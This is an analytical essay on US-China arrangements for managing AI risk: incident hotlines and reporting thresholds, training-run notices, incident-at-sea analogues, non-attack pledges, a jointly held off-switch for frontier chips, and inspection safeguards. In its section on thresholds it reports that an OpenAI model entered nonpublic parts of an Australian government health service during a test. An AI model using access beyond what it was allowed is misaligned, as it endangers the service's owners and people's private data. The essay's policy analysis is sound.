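When officials find something suspicious, they need a contact on the other side who will answer and can find out what happened. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its messages by telegraph runner, according to Lawfare. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline the following year. It used written text, which is harder to misunderstand than a hurried conversation through interpreters.

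The United States and China have had a presidential phone link since 1998 and agreed in 2008 to set up a defense line, according to War on the Rocks. Neither is well suited to an AI emergency. Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, note that a call on the defense line requires 48 hours' notice. Calls to Beijing went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided near Hainan Island in 2001.

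The first official U.S.-China talks on AI risks, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Interest revived in May 2026, after the release of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. By September, they had held their first AI dialogue under the trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). If AI safety remains part of those talks, a tariff dispute could interrupt the AI discussions too.

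At a summit in late September, Trump and Xi agreed to create a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as calling these "SI incidents", from the administration's term "super intelligence", and China's State Council as calling them "AI incidents". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that neither side has explained which incidents would be serious enough to report.

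They still had not done so by November 17, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It was also unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process".

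The threshold for sending a notice affects which AI incidents the US and China would report to each other. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks unauthorized access by an AI agent would be a likely reason to send one. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the planned US-China channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered nonpublic parts of an Australian government health statistics service during a test, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Washington would have notified Beijing under Triolo's threshold but probably not under Chan's.

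Starting with a low threshold for notification seems better, because routine notices would keep the staff in practice and show each side what an ordinary accident looks like. Notification also depends on companies promptly reporting incidents to their own governments. Triolo says both countries would need to require this before they could agree on when to notify each other.

Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, want civilian agencies to run the channel because governments tend to cut military contacts when relations worsen. They model it on the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow have used to exchange arms control notices since 1988. An IAPS memo, *Operationalizing U.S.-China AI Incident Notification*, recommends a standard text form. A useful form would give the time, the system involved, the networks it reached, whether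 it has stopped, and when the next update will come.

Elmgren and Koh limit this channel to technical facts about shared dangers, such as accidents and thefts by criminals. It excludes disputes over who was responsible, so it would not handle accusations of cheating. The narrow scope makes the channel easier to agree on, but the political step of a response would need a separate commission, like the one that handled the Krasnoyarsk radar.

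Military incidents may need their own hotline. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* describes how an automated defense might respond to suspicious activity and the other country might mistake that response for an attack. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes a military hotline for finding out whether such an act was accidental or unauthorized. Neither government has adopted the idea.

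After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a person involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This goes beyond their countries' 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), so nobody can check what "major" or "involved" means.

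*Call Me Maybe*, a brief review of hotlines, finds little empirical evidence that they work, although the reasons for having them are clear. Hotlines cost so little that the shortage of evidence is a weak argument against building one, but a government should not take greater risks because it has one.

### Notices, incident rules and promises not to attack

Older arms control agreements offer several other ways to prevent a misunderstanding or limit its consequences.

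| Tool | Main precedent | Status for AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | United States and Soviet Union, 1963 | The United States and China have agreed on a channel but published no rules for it |
| Advance notice of large training runs | US-Soviet notices of missile launches, 1988 | No known agreement |
| Incident agreement | US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, 1972 | Researchers' proposals |
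| Promise not to attack listed sites | India and Pakistan, 1988 | Researchers' proposals |
| Observation flights | Open Skies Treaty, 1992 | No known agreement |
| Joint off-switch | No close precedent | Researchers' proposals |

Since 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have had to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles at least 24 hours ahead and give the launch and impact areas. A similar notice for a training run could give the site, start date, number of chips and planned number of operations. Training runs last for weeks, so a month's notice would be practical.

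Such notices could reduce false alarms, though they would not stop anyone from cheating. If they cut the share of honest sites flagged from 5% to 1%, the chance that a site was cheating after one alarm would be 65% instead of 27%. But competitors would learn when a company planned to train its next model. To limit this, the company could send the details only to the verifier and leave out the purpose of the run.

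The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea set rules for how American and Soviet captains should behave near each other and required annual meetings to review what had gone wrong. The United States and China have held similar meetings under a maritime agreement since 1998. Godek and Elmgren propose using the U.S.-China agreement as a model for AI in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. Officials would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely and review each incident afterward, with technical and industry experts in separate groups. The meetings should help most with accidents, because a government that ordered a cyberattack is unlikely to want to review it.

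India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Every January since 1992, including around their 1999 war in Kargil, they have exchanged lists of the sites and their coordinates. The lists are secret, and nobody inspects the sites. The agreement also bans indirect help with an attack, so a country that used somebody else's saboteurs would still be breaking it.

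A similar promise for data centers would have to define whether hacking counts as an attack. It would also conflict with MAIM, as Mazarr's proposed non-attack promise does. A compromise would protect only sites that are open to inspectors, have no military use and stay within the agreed limits, and the protection would end if the owner expelled the inspectors. This would give owners a reason to accept inspection. But a rival that wanted to attack could claim that a site had broken the conditions, so an independent body would need to decide whether it had.

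International agreements already give data centers some protection, but it is weak. In 2015, a UN group of government experts, including Americans and Chinese, agreed that states should not use cyber operations to damage critical infrastructure in peacetime. The norm is voluntary, and each state decides what counts as critical. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions gives special protection to dams, dikes and nuclear power plants, but not to data centers.

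The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory with 72 hours' notice, using cameras that could show details about 30 centimeters across. All members could get copies of the pictures, which gave countries without spy satellites evidence they could trust. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021, and China never joined. Commercial satellites now provide much of this kind of evidence about data centers. Flights would mainly help settle specific disputes, for example by taking thermal images of a building whose owner says it is empty.

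### A joint off-switch

A hotline helps only if the other side is willing to stop. With a joint off-switch, each side could halt the other's frontier AI work without firing a missile. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes proposals in which members hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any member can stop development by withholding its key. The paper assumes that no such system exists, because none has been built.

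In one possible design, the chips at a frontier campus run only while they have a current permit signed by both sides. If permits last a week and one side refuses to sign the next one, the chips stop within seven days. If AI progress were moving at ten times its normal pace, those seven days could still bring ten weeks' worth of progress. Daily permits would stop the chips sooner, but a one-day communications failure would also stop every campus.

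Either country could use the switch for blackmail, for example by threatening to shut down the other's AI industry in a dispute over Taiwan. The switch would be less useful for this if it covered only frontier training, not services for customers, and if one refusal stopped both countries' campuses. A country that was far behind might still be happy to stop both. Requiring two signatures out of three, with the third from a neutral body, would prevent one side from acting alone, but it would weaken the guarantee that makes the switch attractive.

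A cheater could also use chips that don't need a permit, or break the security of chips that do, so an off-switch has to be combined with chip tracking and inspections. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the question of whether agreements against secrecy could come first, such as a ban on putting data centers in bunkers or on submarines. It also raises the question of what kind of warning event would persuade states to replace threats of sabotage with a shared switch. Governments could install the switch before they agree on when to use it, which would save time if such an event occurred.

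### When inspection helps an attacker

The verifier learns something about a site from every inspection, and some of that knowledge would help it choose targets. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which searched Iraq for banned weapons from 1991, is an example of how badly this can damage trust.

Iraq hid weapons programs, obstructed the inspectors, and accused them of spying for the United States. In December 1998, UNSCOM withdrew its staff shortly before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing. In January 1999, American officials acknowledged that American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. Newspapers also reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's monitoring system to intercept Iraqi military communications, and that information from inspections had helped choose targets for the bombing. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, denied knowingly letting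 the inspections be used for American spying.

UNSCOM never returned to Iraq, and the country had no UN weapons inspections for almost four years. UNSCOM's successor had to employ its own inspectors instead of borrowing them from governments. That reduces the danger of inspectors spying for governments but doesn't remove it, because inspectors looking for hidden sites often need tips from national intelligence agencies, which want something in return.

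Data center inspectors would reveal little by confirming where a large site is, but they could also reveal its substation and cable routes, which cooling pumps have no backup, and when the fewest guards are on duty. An attacker who knew this might disable the site with a small charge or a few drones instead of dozens of missiles.

An agreement can keep most of these details from inspectors. They can count chips without seeing a wiring plan, and network taps can record traffic without a map of the cable routes outside. If inspectors need to enter a plant room, the owner can cover equipment unrelated to the question, as Russia and the United States covered warheads. The owner should not be able to cover a whole building, because it could then hide forbidden chips and claim it was protecting security.

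Both sides should also examine every instrument before and after a visit, and a neutral organization should pay the inspectors and keep their notes. These measures would not stop an inspector from remembering a weak door, so human inspectors should do only what an AI inspector on an isolated computer cannot, such as counting chips.

The inspectors' movements can also cause alarm. After 1998, a government that saw them leave without warning might reasonably expect to be bombed. A fixed rotation, with some inspectors from neutral countries always on site, would prevent routine departures from causing false alarms. If a verifier did plan an attack, it would have to either leave those inspectors in danger or withdraw them and reveal its plan.
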